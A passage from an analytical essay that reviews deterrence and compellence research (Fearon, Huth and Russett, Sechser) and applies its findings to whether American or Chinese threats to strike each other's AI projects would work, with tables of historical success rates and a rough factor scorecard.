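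Suppose 100 states are tempted to challenge a defender's protégé, and the defender answers every challenge with a threat. Eighty of the states are opportunists, who back down when threatened. The other 20 are determined and attack anyway.

| | No alliance | Alliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opportunists that make a challenge | 60 | 5 |
| Determined states that make a challenge | 20 | 15 |
| Total crises | 80 | 20 |
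| Crises in which the threat works | 60 (75%) | 5 (25%) |
| Attacks | 20 | 15 |

The alliance prevents 60 crises and five attacks. But a researcher who studied only the crises would find that threats worked 75% of the time without an alliance and 25% with one, and might conclude that alliances weaken deterrence.

Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, tested this idea on Huth and Russett's data. As he expected, the defender's threats failed more often when it was allied with the protégé or near it, although both made the defender more likely to fight. Trade did not fit this pattern, because defenders that traded more with the protégé were more likely to fight and their threats were more likely to succeed.

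His argument also suggests that strong defenders may succeed partly because of the issues challengers choose, as well as because of their own armies. Challengers tend to confront a strong defender only over issues it doesn't seem to care about much, and are then relatively willing to back down when it unexpectedly makes a threat.

Fearon compares two German decisions. In the winter of 1902–3, Germany used gunships to press Venezuela to pay its debts, after American officials indicated they would not oppose it. When the United States unexpectedly assembled a large fleet in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although it was doubtful that President Roosevelt would have gone to war. In 1914, the German chancellor apparently thought there was at least an even chance that Russia would fight for Serbia, and backed Austria anyway. Russia's threats were much more credible than Roosevelt's,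 but they failed because Germany had already accepted the risk. Fearon calls this evidence supportive rather than decisive, and stresses that credibility doesn't make threats fail. In any single crisis, a more credible threat should still be more likely to work.

This is awkward for MAIM, because if China crossed a clear US red line, it would show that it was prepared to risk an attack, and a further threat would be unlikely to stop it. In a first confrontation with no declared red line, a project could alarm a rival before the government behind it had decided to accept that risk. An unexpected threat might then work, as Roosevelt's did.

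### Later studies of deterrence

Later researchers have disputed several of these findings, especially those on alliances and nuclear weapons. Signorino and Tarar (2006) built the sequence of decisions into their statistical model and found that nuclear weapons, alliances, trade, arms transfers, the balance of forces and regime type influenced what states did. For many of these factors, an increase could raise the chance of success in one range and lower it in another.

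*Conceptual and Selection Bias Issues in Deterrence* uses a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985 and treats compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. It finds that alliances predict behaviour more reliably than earlier researchers assumed, and that more powerful states are less likely to give way. The last result matters here because the United States and China are both very powerful targets.

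Huth, Gelpi and Bennett examined 97 deterrence encounters among great powers from 1816 to 1984. These encounters are closer to a Chinese-American crisis than many of the original cases are. Deterrence theory was considerably better than structural realism, its main rival, at explaining which encounters escalated. But most of the period came before nuclear weapons, so even this sample is only a rough guide to what the United States and China would do.

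### Threats to make a rival stop

A demand that a rival shut down an AI project would be compellence, which these deterrence studies mostly leave out. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 cases in which a state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. It excludes threats between states already at war and demands to drop a policy the target had not yet carried out. Its definition would cover a demand to shut down a running AI project but not a warning against starting one.

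The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41%. That is lower than Huth's 59% for deterrence and the 50% that Vesna Danilovic found for deterrence among great powers. Sechser treats this comparison as tentative because the two kinds of threat arise from different kinds of crisis.

His most surprising result is that powerful threateners did worse.

| Threatener | Threats | Full compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
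| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target did not | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Made a show of force | 162 | 50% |
| Made no show of force | 48 | 13% |
| Democracy | 65 | 40% |
| Not a democracy | 145 | 42% |

Sechser's explanation is that giving in to a powerful state puts more of the target's reputation at stake, because a powerful state is more likely to come back with further demands. Suppose the target would lose 20 units by complying and another 40 if the threatener made a second demand. If a weak state has a 10% chance of making one and a strong state has a 60% chance, the target's average loss from complying is 24 with the weak state and 44 with the strong one. By resisting, it might lose 30 against the weak state and 40 against the strong one, which can do more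 damage. The target therefore gives in to the weak state and resists the strong one.

Other explanations are possible. A weak state may threaten only when it is almost sure of success, while a strong one can demand more because it can fall back on force. Sechser compared one characteristic at a time, so his results can't distinguish between these explanations. In later work, discussed above, he and Matthew Fuhrmann also found that nuclear-armed states had no advantage when making threats.

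The result for shows of force is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Moving troops may persuade the target, or the states that move them may be the ones that are ready to fight. The small gap between democracies and other states also gives little support to the idea that stronger audience costs would help American threats.

### Scoring a threat against an AI project

The table applies these findings to each power's threat to attack the other's AI development. "Helps" and "hurts" refer to the chance that the threat works, and the scores are rough judgements.

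| Factor | American threat against a Chinese project | Chinese threat against an American project | Can outsiders judge it? | Similar past cases? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local military balance | Probably hurts, since a strike might only delay the project | Probably hurts, for the same reason | Partly, because cyber capabilities are secret | No, armies were usually defending territory |
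| Nuclear weapons | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes | Few |
| Ties to a protégé | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Not relevant | No |
| Past behaviour | Mixed | Little recent evidence | Yes, but its meaning is disputed | Yes, though none concerns AI |
| Bargaining style | Unknown | Unknown | Only once a crisis starts | Yes |
| Demand to stop work already under way | Hurts | Hurts | Yes, if the demand is public | Few between major powers |
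| Superior overall strength | May hurt | Doesn't apply | Yes | Mostly against weaker states |
| Show of force | Helps before a missile strike, but not before secret sabotage | The same | Yes for missiles, no for sabotage | Yes |
| Target's determination | Unknown | Unknown | No | Yes, but researchers can't measure it directly |

The local military balance is the best-supported factor in Huth and Russett's work, but it is difficult to apply to threats against AI projects. The defenders they studied had to stop an army from taking territory, which usually meant having enough troops nearby. A state that threatens an AI project has to destroy something deep inside its rival's borders. Outsiders can count missiles and bombers, but they can't tell whether either government already has malware in the right data centre.

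In Huth and Russett's cases, trade gave the defender a reason to fight because it tied the defender to the state it was protecting. Trade between the United States and China has the opposite effect, because it ties the threatener to its target. A threatener that feared a rival's superintelligence would be protecting itself, so its stake might be larger than that of most defenders in the sample, but trade statistics would not measure that stake.

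The United States has attacked Iran's nuclear sites but not North Korea's, and China has not fought a war since 1979. Huth's finding about past behaviour concerned earlier confrontations between the same two states, and the United States and China have never had one over AI.

Judged on overall strength, the American threat rates slightly worse than the Chinese one because the United States spends more on its military. I give this little weight. Only 20 of the 242 pairs of states in Sechser's data pair two major powers, so most of the strong threateners that failed were confronting much weaker countries. China also has nuclear weapons, which puts an American threat in the group with a 46% success rate rather than the one with 18%, though that group is too varied for either figure to serve as a forecast.

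The nearest historical equivalents among those 20 pairs are probably the Cuban missile crisis and a 1970 dispute in which the United States objected to a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos, Cuba. The Soviet Union gave way both times, which shows that a nuclear superpower can abandon a valuable military project under threat. But in both cases the United States had much stronger forces nearby and could check compliance from the air. A president who demanded an end to AI research inside China would have neither advantage.
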